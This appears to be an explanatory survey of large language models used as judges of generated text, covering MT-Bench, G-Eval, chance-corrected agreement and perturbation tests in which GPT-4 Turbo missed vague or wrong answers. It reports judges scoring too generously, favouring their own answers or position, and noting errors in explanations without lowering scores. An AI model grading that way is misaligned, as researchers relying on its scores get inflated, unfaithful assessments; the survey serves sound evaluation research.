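# GPT-4 as a judge of generated text: generic answers, missed errors and the effect of instructions

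## What is a language-model judge, and how is one tested?

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or classify text, usually another model's. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, grade benchmark answers and supply feedback for training new models. The practice spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, which soon became the usual judge. Complaints followed that GPT-4 seemed to rate vague answers too highly, missed plausible errors and did better only when the prompt specified what to look for.

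Language-model judges filled a gap left by older metrics that compare wording. BLEU, used for machine translation, and ROUGE, used for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer, which the testers take to be correct. This works tolerably when good answers look alike, but it fails on open-ended requests. For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked chatbots for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and two excellent posts might share hardly any wording. These metrics would also give a high score to a summary that copied its reference but reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding "not".

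SummEval is a collection of news summaries that people have rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) found in *G-EVAL* that three versions of ROUGE correlated with those ratings at only 0.165 to 0.205, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. ROUGE had done better on some other datasets. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) suggests this is because the annotators for those datasets rated each summary by comparing it with the reference text, which favours a word-counting metric.

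### The prompt and the three modes

A judge prompt has a fairly fixed anatomy. Here is an invented one:

> Rate the accuracy of the answer below from 1 (mostly false) to 5 (no errors). Check each factual statement before you decide. Reply with the number only. The question was why bread dough rises, and the answer was "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps."

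The prompt states the task, the criterion, the scale, the procedure and the form of the reply, then supplies the material to be judged. A rubric is a fuller set of written criteria that describes what earns each score. Without the sentence about checking each statement, the prompt would not specify what rating accuracy involves. Much of the argument over GPT-4 as a judge is about instructions of this kind.

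This prompt is for single-answer scoring, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues list a third mode, in which the prompt also contains a reference answer; judging without one is called reference-free. Scoring ten chatbots takes ten judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes 45. But single-answer scoring can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes. A reference answer has to be produced first, but GPT-4 passed far fewer wrong mathematics answers when the prompt included a solution.

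### Two results that made the practice respectable

In G-Eval, a method by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 receives a task description and a criterion, writes its own list of evaluation steps, and then gives a score from 1 to 5. Models tend to return whole numbers, and to return one of them most often, which produces ties, so the researchers sampled GPT-4's score 20 times and averaged the results. The averaged scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings on SummEval.

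Spearman correlation here measures how closely GPT-4 and the human raters agree on the order of different summaries of the same article. It does not measure whether the scores are too high or too low, since adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. This is a serious omission when the complaint is that the judge is too lenient. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) did examine the level of the scores, and describes GPT-4's as "overly generous". GPT-4 gave one system full marks for consistency on every summary, so no correlation could be computed there.

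The figure also doesn't measure how well a judge ranks whole systems. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ROUGE-1's correlation with human consistency ratings is 0.153 at the level of individual summaries and 0.744 at the level of systems. A poor judge of single texts can still rank the systems that wrote them reasonably well, because its errors average out over many texts.

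Two more cautions apply to the 0.514. ROUGE was a weak baseline, since UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, had already reached 0.474 in the same comparison. The figure also comes from one method on one dataset. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave the later GPT-4o the instructions that human annotators had received, where these existed, and got 0.35 on SummEval. Across their datasets with graded ratings, GPT-4o averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.17 on one set of Chinese–English translations to 0.82 on step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

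The other result comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on writing, reasoning, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers they preferred. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time on the first turn, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. The often-repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from this study.

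The 85% excludes ties, including cases where GPT-4 reversed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which the researchers counted as ties. This removes about 36% of the comparisons. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement also depended on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. The 85% measures how often GPT-4 picks the answer people prefer, not whether that answer is true. The researchers point out that their votes combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one preference.

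They also described three biases that later work has continued to test. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after they were swapped in only 65% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found position biases ranging from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer regardless of content. GPT-4 wrongly preferred padded lists in 8.7% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 91.3%. Using a single pairwise prompt, Norman's team found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 in every judge. Self-preference is a bias towards the judge's own writing. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, but there was too little data to determine whether this was self-preference.

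### Agreement with people, and what chance does to it

Both landmark results come from comparing a judge's verdicts with people's. The simplest measure, the percentage of verdicts that match, makes a judge look better than it is whenever one verdict is common. Suppose people have marked 80 of 100 answers right and 20 wrong, and three judges mark the same answers.

| | Lenient judge | Even-handed judge | Judge that passes everything |
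|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, of 80 | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Wrong answers passed, of 20 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 63% | 82% |
| Scott's π | 0.31 | 0.59 | −0.11 |

The lenient judge and the even-handed judge have the same raw agreement, but the lenient judge passes 75% of wrong answers as correct, while the even-handed judge passes 15%. This share is called the false-accept rate. A judge that reads nothing still reaches 80% raw agreement.

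Chance-corrected agreement subtracts what guessing would give:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Scott's π calculates chance agreement from each label's average share across the two raters. People called 80% of the answers right and the lenient judge called 95% right, an average of 87.5%, so chance agreement is 0.875² + 0.125², or 78%. Cohen's kappa (κ) uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' separate shares for each label instead of squaring their average. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

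Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, show the effect on real judges. They took 400 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, had nine models answer them, and asked a range of judges to mark each answer correct or incorrect with the reference answers in view. The task was easy enough that individual people matched the human majority 98.5% of the time, a π of 0.96. Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its π was only 0.59. The damage is plain in the marks. It gave one of the nine models 82.75% where people gave 56.5%. (Exact word matching gave the same model 0.25%, because a chatty correct answer never matches the reference to the letter.)

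GPT-4 Turbo did far better, with a π of 0.87, and it was not lenient across the board. It marked seven of the nine models slightly lower than people did. In a breakdown of one model's wrong answers, it caught 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" for Edward VI. It may have been lenient towards incomplete answers because the basic judge prompt, unlike the human annotators' written rules, did not say that under-specified answers count as wrong.

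Chance correction also needs care. Norman and colleagues report that GPT-4o matches 83.2% of MT-Bench's human votes but has a κ of only 0.451, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But the percentage leaves out ties, while the κ appears to include them. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 83.2% agreement would give a κ of about 0.66, so the handling of ties probably explains a good part of the gap. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known, and that π and κ can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well. It instead averages the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the table above this gives 62.5%, 85% and 50%, the same order as π. For assessing leniency, reporting the false-accept rate matters more than which of these measures is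 used.

### Perturbation tests

Agreement with human ratings is an imperfect test of a judge, whichever formula is used to calculate it. Bavaresco and colleagues note that people and models may agree because they share a bias. If both like a confident, well-organised answer that contains a mistake, the judge's agreement score goes up.

A perturbation test avoids this by changing an answer in one known way and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. In the bread example, replacing "carbon dioxide" with "oxygen" should lower the accuracy score, while replacing "gives off" with "releases" should not affect it. The test needs both kinds of change because a judge that marked down every edited text would catch all the errors but couldn't tell them from harmless rewording. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call responding to errors sensitivity and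 ignoring harmless changes invariance. The basic result is a miss rate, the share of deliberately damaged answers that the judge doesn't penalize.

A miss rate covers only the errors that testers chose to plant, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted. It also depends on the testers being right that each edit matters to the quality being judged, since a judge of fluency, for example, should ignore a factual error.

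### Which GPT-4?

"GPT-4" can refer to several models. MT-Bench and G-Eval used the original 2023 model, Thakur's team used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Papers do not always distinguish between them. For example, *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a "GPT-4 win rate", but the judge was GPT-4o.

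Stronger models have since replaced all three at the frontier, but how much better they are as judges depends on what they judge. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured a κ of 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, a model of March 2026. On MT-Bench's preference votes, the same models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. Old findings about missed errors therefore need checking on new judges. Researchers also still use the older models. For example, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade safety, counselling and medical answers.

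### The complaints as claims

These tools make the three complaints testable. If GPT-4 scores vague answers too highly, its score should hold steady or rise when someone removes the figures and conditions from a good answer and leaves generic statements, such as "the drug reduces pain" with no mention of how much or for whom. If it accepts plausible errors, it should have a high miss rate or false-accept rate on mistakes that a competent reader would catch.

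The complaint that GPT-4 improves as a judge only when told what to check contains two claims. The first is that explicit instructions lower its miss rate without also making it reject good answers. The second is that nothing else brings this improvement, which is false if a reference answer, a stronger model or a search tool does so without those instructions.

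## Does GPT-4 lower its score when a good answer is made vague or wrong?

GPT-4 Turbo usually did not lower its score when a good answer was made vague. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged good answers in 22 ways and counted how often a judge failed to mark them down. When the prompt asked only for a score, GPT-4 Turbo failed to mark down 91% of the answers in the category that covers vagueness, 56% to 70% of those containing a false statement, depending on the kind of false statement, and 19% of those with a calculation error.

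They also found that, in single-answer scoring, GPT-4 missed more errors when the prompt added a rubric or named a criterion. This complicates the complaint that GPT-4 improves only when told what to check.

### How the test worked

The researchers, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, started with 500 English prompts. They took some from six existing test sets and two collections of mathematics problems, and wrote the rest themselves. The prompts covered long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo answered each one, and the researchers checked a quarter of the answers by hand. The answers did not have to be perfect, because the researchers were only testing whether a damaged answer scores lower than the original.

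GPT-4 Turbo then damaged the answers, following separate instructions for each of the 22 kinds of damage. It changed "Poland" to "London", 1987 to 1887 and πr² to 2πr, removed important facts, put events in the wrong order and ignored formats that the question had asked for. Seventeen graduate students compared each result with the original, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an edit only if they thought the edited answer deserved a lower score, and they repaired edits that had not come out as intended. This produced 1,884 damaged answers.

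The remaining 516 of the 2,400 altered answers were controls, with changes that should not affect the score. Some had been altered to make them worse, but the students considered the changes harmless. Others were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that were meant to keep every fact, and people checked a sample of these.

The definition of a miss depends on the judging mode. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores the original and the damaged answer separately, and it misses the damage if the score does not fall. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares the two answers twice, once in each order, and it misses the damage unless it chooses the original both times. In scoring with a reference answer, the original serves as the reference, and the judge misses the damage only if it gives the damaged answer full marks. This last test is easier to pass than the other two, because a damaged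 answer that gets 9 out of 10 counts as caught even if the judge would also have given 9 to a harmless paraphrase.

### Missing information was harder to catch than false information

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo missed each kind of damage in single-answer scoring. A named criterion is an instruction to assess one particular quality, which for factual questions was hallucination (made-up content). Every prompt except the first also asked for an explanation. In the last row a high number is good, because it is how often a harmless change did not affect the score.

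| Change (number of answers) | Score only | Score and explanation | Rubric | Named criterion | Criterion and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness, irrelevance or lost context (90) | 91% | 67% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Important fact removed (69) | 94% | 64% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| False fact added (68) | 65% | 56% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Fact swapped for a similar, wrong one (94) | 56% | 51% | 64% | 69% | 70% |
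| Fact reversed (91) | 57% | 46% | 65% | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong number (74) | 70% | 59% | 77% | 76% | 80% |
| Events or steps out of order (71) | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Incoherence (91) | 14% | 10% | 48% | 36% | 51% |
| Calculation error (149) | 19% | 23% | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Harmless change, score unchanged (516) | 83% | 71% | 96% | 96% | 97% |

GPT-4 Turbo was good at catching answers that had been made incoherent, and fairly good at catching arithmetic errors. It did worse on false statements, and worse still on missing information. Omissions are probably harder to catch because there is no statement in the text to check. For example, "Natural processes in the dough make it rise" is a useless answer to the earlier question about why bread dough rises, but nothing in it is false. To mark it down, a judge has to work out what a fuller answer would have contained.

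The result on vagueness looks worse when compared with the controls, which were answers changed in harmless ways. With the score-only prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score for about one in ten of the vague answers but changed its score for 17% of the controls. With the explanation prompt, it lowered its score for 33% of the vague answers and changed its score for 29% of the controls. The comparison is rough, because some of the control scores may have gone up and the controls came from all four types of task. Still, there is no sign that GPT-4 Turbo penalised vagueness beyond the usual variation in its scores with the score-only prompt, and little sign that it did with the explanation prompt.

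Asking GPT-4 for an explanation cut the share of vague answers it missed by 24 percentage points. But its scores also became 12 points less stable under harmless changes, so some of the extra catches are probably due to chance.

Doddapaneni and colleagues report that even the best models missed over half of the damage on average. Whether this holds for GPT-4 Turbo depends on the prompt. Their counts add up to a miss rate of 58% across all damaged answers with the score-only prompt and 48% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. With a rubric, a named criterion or both, the rate was 67% to 69%.

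GPT-4 Turbo was not unusually lenient for its time. With the explanation prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro also missed 67% in the vagueness category, and Claude 3 Opus missed 79%.

### Why did rubrics make things worse?

The scoring scale probably explains part of this result. The two rubric prompts had GPT-4 Turbo score from 1 to 3. The paper doesn't state the scale for the plain prompts, but its illustration of single-answer scoring shows a 9 out of 10. On a three-point scale, a vague answer judged slightly worse than a very good one must get either full marks or the middle score.

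When GPT-4 Turbo scored answers out of 10 with a reference answer in view, its penalties tended to be small. It marked down 58 of the 90 answers in the vagueness category, and 39 of those lost only one point. Penalties that small could easily disappear on a three-point scale.

The researchers widened the rubric scale to five points, which helped a little. With the rubric alone, misses fell from 85% to 76% on long-form writing, which includes the vagueness category, and from 73% to 69% on factual answers. But GPT-4 had missed only 57% and 54%, respectively, with the plain prompt with an explanation. The researchers didn't try a ten-point rubric, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the scale.

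Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, scored answers from 1 to 5 against a reference, once with a general rubric and once with a rubric written for the type of task. With the specific rubric, its misses rose from 46% to 62% on factual answers and from 41% to 51% on long-form writing. Its misses on vagueness stayed at 44%, and those on reasoning fell from 18% to 12%. For this judge at least, more specific criteria could lead to more misses even when the scale stayed the same.

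Rubrics made GPT-4 Turbo miss more damage, but a more favourable reading is that they mostly made it less reactive to edits of any kind, without clearly making it worse at telling a damaged fact from a harmless rewording. On factual answers, GPT-4 Turbo caught 46% of the damage and reacted to 29% of the harmless changes when given the plain prompt with an explanation, a gap of 17 points. With the rubric prompt, it caught 27% and reacted to 4%, a gap of 23 points. On long-form writing, however, the rubric narrowed the gap from 14 points to 11.

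That defence doesn't work for vagueness, because GPT-4 Turbo had almost stopped penalising it, however steady its scores were elsewhere. Of the 90 answers made vague, it marked down two when given a rubric, one when given a named criterion and none when given both.

### Comparing two answers, or comparing with a reference

Naming the criteria did help when GPT-4 Turbo saw the original and damaged answers side by side. The next table compares pairwise judging with and without a named criterion, and also shows single-answer scoring with a reference. All three prompts asked for an explanation.

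| Change | Pairwise, no criterion | Pairwise, named criterion | Single answer with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness, irrelevance or lost context | 72% | 46% | 36% |
| Important fact removed | 65% | 93% | 52% |
| False fact added | 45% | 40% | 3% |
| Fact swapped for a similar, wrong one | 19% | 36% | 1% |
| Fact reversed | 57% | 33% | 0% |
| Wrong number | 52% | 39% | 8% |
| Events or steps out of order | 100% | 100% | 66% |
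| Incoherence | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| Calculation error | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Harmless change, treated as equal or given full marks | 74% | 71% | 63% |

The criterion cut misses on vagueness from 72% to 46%, and scores stayed almost as steady under the harmless changes. But misses on removed facts rose from 65% to 93%. The criterion for factual questions was hallucination, and an answer that leaves out a fact hasn't made anything up, so GPT-4 Turbo may simply have followed the instruction. If so, naming a criterion can make the judge miss more of the faults that the criterion doesn't cover. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because misses also rose when facts were swapped for similar but wrong ones, which a check for hallucination should catch.

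The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 Turbo often failed to penalize vague answers, but not the stronger claim that it preferred them. Across all five pairwise prompts, it never chose the damaged answer in both orders for any of the 90 pairs in the vagueness category. Its misses were ties and inconsistent verdicts. The single-answer tables can't show whether it preferred vague answers, because they don't separate scores that stayed level from scores that rose.

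GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the damaged answer for one kind of edit, in which the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the request. When the prompt included both a named criterion and detailed rules, it consistently chose the damaged version for 65 of 81 pairs and the original for only two. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same kind of prompt, chose the damaged version for 20 and the original for 25. GPT-4 Turbo may tend to choose answers that fill in details the user never supplied. Some of these edits may also have made the answer more useful, even if the students thought otherwise.

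Showing the judge a reference answer reduced missed errors the most. With the reference, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with damaged facts and 21% of all damaged answers. Among the factual edits, it still missed removed facts most often, giving full marks to about half of the answers that lacked an important fact, even though the reference included it.

The drop is partly due to the easier definition of a miss. GPT-4 Turbo also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless changes. The miss rate can be misleading on its own. With a reference, Llama-3 70B missed just 1% of damaged facts, but it marked nearly everything down, giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions.

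GPT-4 Turbo's gain with a reference did not come only from penalizing changes more strictly. On factual answers, it caught 89% of the damage and penalized 37% of the harmless changes, a gap of 52 points. The gap was 17 points for the plain prompt with an explanation. But the set-up made damage easier to spot, because the damaged answer matched the reference word for word everywhere else. A real answer usually also differs from its reference in many harmless ways.

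### Errors in the explanation that did not affect the score

A judge can give a damaged answer the same score as the original because it doesn't detect the error, or because it detects the error but doesn't lower the score. To tell these apart, the researchers took the cases where GPT-4 Turbo had scored both answers the same and had GPT-3.5 Turbo check whether GPT-4 Turbo's explanations mentioned any mistake.

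With the plain prompt, GPT-4 mentioned a problem in its explanations for 140 of the 904 missed answers, or 15%. With prompts that included a rubric, a named criterion or both, the share was between 10% and 17%. Reading the explanations would therefore have caught only a small share of the misses.

Factual answers judged on hallucination were an exception. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 answers it had missed, compared with 21 of 260 under the plain prompt. If those answers count as caught, GPT-4 Turbo missed 51% of factual damage under the criterion and 50% under the plain prompt. The criterion seems to have made it less likely to take marks off for factual errors, but about as good at finding them. This would make sense if the scale was too coarse for small penalties, but the paper does not give the scale for the prompt with a criterion and no rubric.

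For vague answers, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations rarely mentioned a mistake when it missed the problem. They did so for five of the 60 missed answers under the plain prompt and five of 89 with a named criterion. The explanations therefore give little evidence that the model detected the vagueness without penalizing it.

These counts are approximate because GPT-3.5 Turbo checked only whether an explanation mentioned a mistake. An explanation that mentioned a different mistake from the planted one would have counted as a success.

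### How far the result can be trusted

A preference for its own writing can't be the main reason GPT-4 Turbo missed vagueness. It wrote the answers, damaged them and then judged them, so it might have rated even the damaged versions too highly. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of the originals and missed at least as much. A preference for GPT-4 Turbo's wording could still have lowered the scores of the controls, many of which were in Gemini's wording.

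The vagueness category also combines different faults (vagueness, irrelevance and lack of context), and the results don't separate them. An answer that goes off topic, for example, is grouped with one that replaces "cuts the risk by 12% in adults over 60" with "reduces risk". The 91% is therefore not a miss rate for generic statements alone. Removed facts are a cleaner category, and the similar result there (94%) makes it more plausible that GPT-4 often misses lost detail.

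The experiment also lacks scores from people working under the judge's conditions. The students saw the original and damaged versions together, with the differences highlighted and GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of why each edit was damaging. A single-answer judge sees one text and no highlighting. GPT-4 Turbo missed 89% of the answers with spelling mistakes when it gave only a score, but a person marking separate answers might well have let many of those pass too. The experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo penalised the edits less than careful readers thought it should, but not that people scoring one answer at a time would have done better.

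### Do newer judges still do this?

The models in the experiment date from 2024. Later researchers have tended to reuse the design on new material, so it is hard to measure progress on the original 2,400 answers. *MAWILE* (2026), for example, edits the judge's instructions as well as the answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) applies the design to the work of AI research agents, and counts a judge as right only if it scores the original strictly higher than the damaged version.

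The closest follow-up, by members of the same group, is *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested four newer judges on tasks involving images. In one half of the test, the judge saw an image, a question about it and a written answer, which could be sound or damaged. GPT-5.4 missed 44% of the 1,253 damaged answers with a plain single-answer prompt and 45% with a general rubric. Naming the qualities to assess cut this to 28%, the opposite of its effect on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

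The improvement is much less impressive when compared with the results for harmless edits. GPT-5.4 left its score unchanged for 48% of these edits under the plain prompt, but for only 28% with named criteria. Naming the criteria made it more likely to react to every kind of edit, by about the same amount. The scoring method may have contributed. A judge given several criteria gives several scores, which creates more chances for one to change, and the researchers counted damage as missed only if none of the relevant scores changed.

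Pairwise comparison gave stronger evidence of progress. GPT-5.4 failed to choose the original in only 16% of damaged pairs, with or without named criteria. Random variation in the scores can't easily explain this, because the judge had to pick the original whichever answer came first. But GPT-5.4 treated the two answers as equal in only about a fifth of the harmless pairs.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the original reference answer with a newly generated one that said the same thing in other words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, misses on written answers rose from 15% to 19%. This modest rise suggests that word-for-word overlap accounts for only part of the benefit of a reference, at least for this judge. As in 2024, the explanations sometimes mentioned errors that had no effect on the score, mostly in single-answer scoring.

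Their test splits the old vagueness category into separate kinds of damage, including overgeneralization, such as changing "a woman is in a Tesla" to "a woman is in a vehicle", and the omission of important details. Both belong to a group of edits about what is visible in the image, which was among the hardest for the judges in single-answer scoring. That group also contains plain errors, such as wrong colours, so its average does not isolate vagueness either.

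In text-only work, *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges of step-by-step reasoning, with untouched examples as controls. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, detected the most altered steps, but it also raised false alarms on 29.6% of the untouched reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini was better at distinguishing altered from untouched reasoning. When the researchers deleted steps instead of altering them, all three judges tested scored the reasoning too high. When only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek's scores had almost no relation to how much was deleted.

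## Do model judges prefer general statements to specific ones?

There is little evidence that model judges prefer general statements to specific ones. Most results that look like such a preference can be explained by the judge scoring everything too highly or overlooking what an answer leaves out. GPT-4 Turbo's results on altered answers fit the second explanation. It rarely gave the vague version a lower score, but when it compared the two versions directly, it never chose the vague one in both orders of presentation.

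ChatGPT-5 is the closest to an exception. When asked in 2026 how best to report a medical finding, it picked a bare generic sentence in 52% of chats, while about 6% of people did. But recommending a wording is a different task from grading an answer.

### Telling a preference from an oversight

A suitable experiment would start with a good answer that contains numbers and conditions. The testers would write a generic version of the same length, tone and fluency, keeping every statement true, and have the judge compare the two in both orders. A judge that overlooks vagueness would declare ties or choose each version about equally often, while one that prefers generic text would choose the generic version more often.

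Single-answer scoring can also distinguish a judge that overlooks vagueness from one that prefers it, if the testers record whether each score rises or falls. Making answers vaguer should raise scores about as often as it lowers them if the judge overlooks vagueness, and more often if the judge prefers it.

The experiment also needs scores from people, because a judge that overrates vague answers may overrate all answers. Suppose people give specific answers an average of 3.5 out of 5 and vague ones 2.5, while a judge gives them 4.5 and 3.5. The judge overrates the vague answers by a point, but it penalises vagueness as much as people do. If it gave 4.5 and 4.2, it would penalise vagueness less than people do. It would prefer vague answers only if it scored them above specific ones.

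### Empty sentences that sound profound

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 2015 psychology experiment in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate sentences that sound deep but mean very little, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues gave the same 30 sentences to GPT-4 and five other models, along with ten mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and ten motivational ones. The scale ran from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound).

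GPT-4 rated the empty sentences 3.70 on average, while people rated them 2.56. The researchers count ratings below 3 as "not profound", but 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", so people found the sentences a little profound too.

However, GPT-4 also overrated the mundane and motivational sentences. A test found no significant difference between sentence types in how much GPT-4 overrated them (p = 0.39), although with ten sentences in each of the smaller groups, it could have missed a modest difference. GPT-4 also ranked the types in the same order as humans did, with motivational sentences highest, then empty ones, then mundane ones. This looks like general leniency, as in the example of the judge that adds a point to everything.

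Some of the weaker models did overrate empty sentences in particular. Flan-T5 XL and Vicuna 13B overrated only those, and two versions of Llama-2 13B overrated them most. Tk-Instruct underrated even the motivational sentences. One version of Llama-2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly, and it gave higher ratings than the version without this training. The training may therefore encourage leniency, but only one pair of models was compared.

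The researchers tried ten prompts:

- One repeated the instructions that people had received in 2015.
- Two added worked examples, with either one or three empty sentences and an explanation that their words do not combine into any meaning.
- Seven asked for some kind of reasoning. One told the model to think step by step, and the others told it to compare the sentence with mundane sentences, motivational ones or both.

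Only the two prompts with worked examples lowered GPT-4's ratings of the empty sentences, to about the human level. Its ratings of the other sentences did not change significantly, so the examples hadn't simply made it stricter. But the examples nearly gave the answer away, since one of them, "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity", is plainly the same sort of sentence as those in the test. GPT-4 could recognise this type of sentence after seeing a labelled example, but that doesn't show it could detect other kinds of emptiness.

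The failure of the reasoning prompts is less informative than it looks, because each model had to give its rating as a single token (a word or part of a word), which apparently left no room for reasoning.

GPT-4 was probably not reproducing ratings from its training data, because two further sets of 30 new sentences gave similar results. However, rating a single sentence for profundity differs from grading an answer, because the sentence does not respond to a question and there is no more specific version that the judge should have preferred.

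### Generic statements about science

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary generic statements. They wrote each of 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine in three ways. The generic version used the present tense, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The second used the past tense, and the third hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They collected ratings from 432 people and 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on how credible each conclusion was, how widely it applied and how likely the rater was to follow it up.

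The table shows how much higher the models' ratings were than laypeople's on the five-point scales. The gaps for the generic wording are as reported. Each of the others is the generic-wording gap plus the reported change for that wording.

| Rating and wording | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, generic | +1.05 | +0.69 |
| Credibility, past tense | +1.09 | +0.73 |
| Credibility, hedged | +0.92 | +0.62 |
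| How widely it applies, generic | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| How widely it applies, past tense | +0.45 | +0.81 |
| How widely it applies, hedged | +0.26 | +0.55 |

Both models rated the generic statements as more credible than laypeople did, but their ratings of the other versions were higher by nearly the same amount. ChatGPT-5's gap with laypeople was slightly smaller for hedged statements, but not significantly so (p = 0.067). When rating how widely a conclusion applied, the models differed most from laypeople on the past-tense versions. The ratings therefore suggest that both models rate research findings as more credible than laypeople do, whatever the wording. The higher ratings may be partly justified, since the conclusions came from leading journals and DeepSeek often cited related findings in its reasons.

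The better evidence of a preference comes from a final question about how to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. The options were "XYZ is an effective treatment", the same claim after "This study suggests that", a version with "might", and a version in the past tense. ChatGPT-5 chose the first, generic version in 26 of 50 chats and "suggests" in the other 24. Its stated reasons for choosing the generic were often that it was confident, direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose the generic only twice. Among people who made a choice, 64% picked "suggests".

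ChatGPT-5 does have this preference, but DeepSeek's answers show that not all language models share it. The preference is also for bold statements more than for vague ones. The options differed in tense and caution, but none was specific, since none gave the size of the effect or described the patients. A generic statement can also be broader than its evidence supports, which is a different fault from giving too little information.

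### Why a generic statement can pass a truth check

Another reason that judges let generic statements through may be that such statements are hard to make false. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. An earlier study of human judgments summarised the pattern for statements that describe a feature of a kind:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

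A is how acceptable people find the statement, from −3 to +3. P is how common they think the feature is within the kind, from 0 to 100, and C is how strongly the feature points to that kind, from −3 to +3. The score is 0.71 for a distinctive feature (C = 2) that only 10% of the kind have, so people tend to accept the statement. It is −0.47 for an undistinctive feature (C = −1) that half of the kind have. This is how people can accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do.

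In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the 84 statements from that study and 732 others from an existing collection. The models weighed the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. Their acceptance of a statement depended most on whether they judged it factually true. They were also less willing to accept a statement if they thought it claimed too much, but this effect appeared mainly in the larger models and on the statements from the existing collection.

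The models were selective about which generics they accepted. They rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had rated as accurate. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

The researchers did not compare generic statements with specific ones, so their results can't show whether judges prefer either kind. But the results do suggest how a judge could miss vagueness without preferring it. "The drug reduces pain" may be acceptable even if the drug works for a minority of patients or reduces pain only slightly, so a judge that checks only for truth would pass the statement.

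### Do judges reward detail instead?

The opposite complaint is concreteness bias, in which a judge rewards an answer for its numbers, citations and technical terms without checking them. Authority bias is a narrower version, in which the judge rewards references to experts and official sources. A judge with either bias would tend to score specific answers above generic ones, even when the specific ones are wrong.

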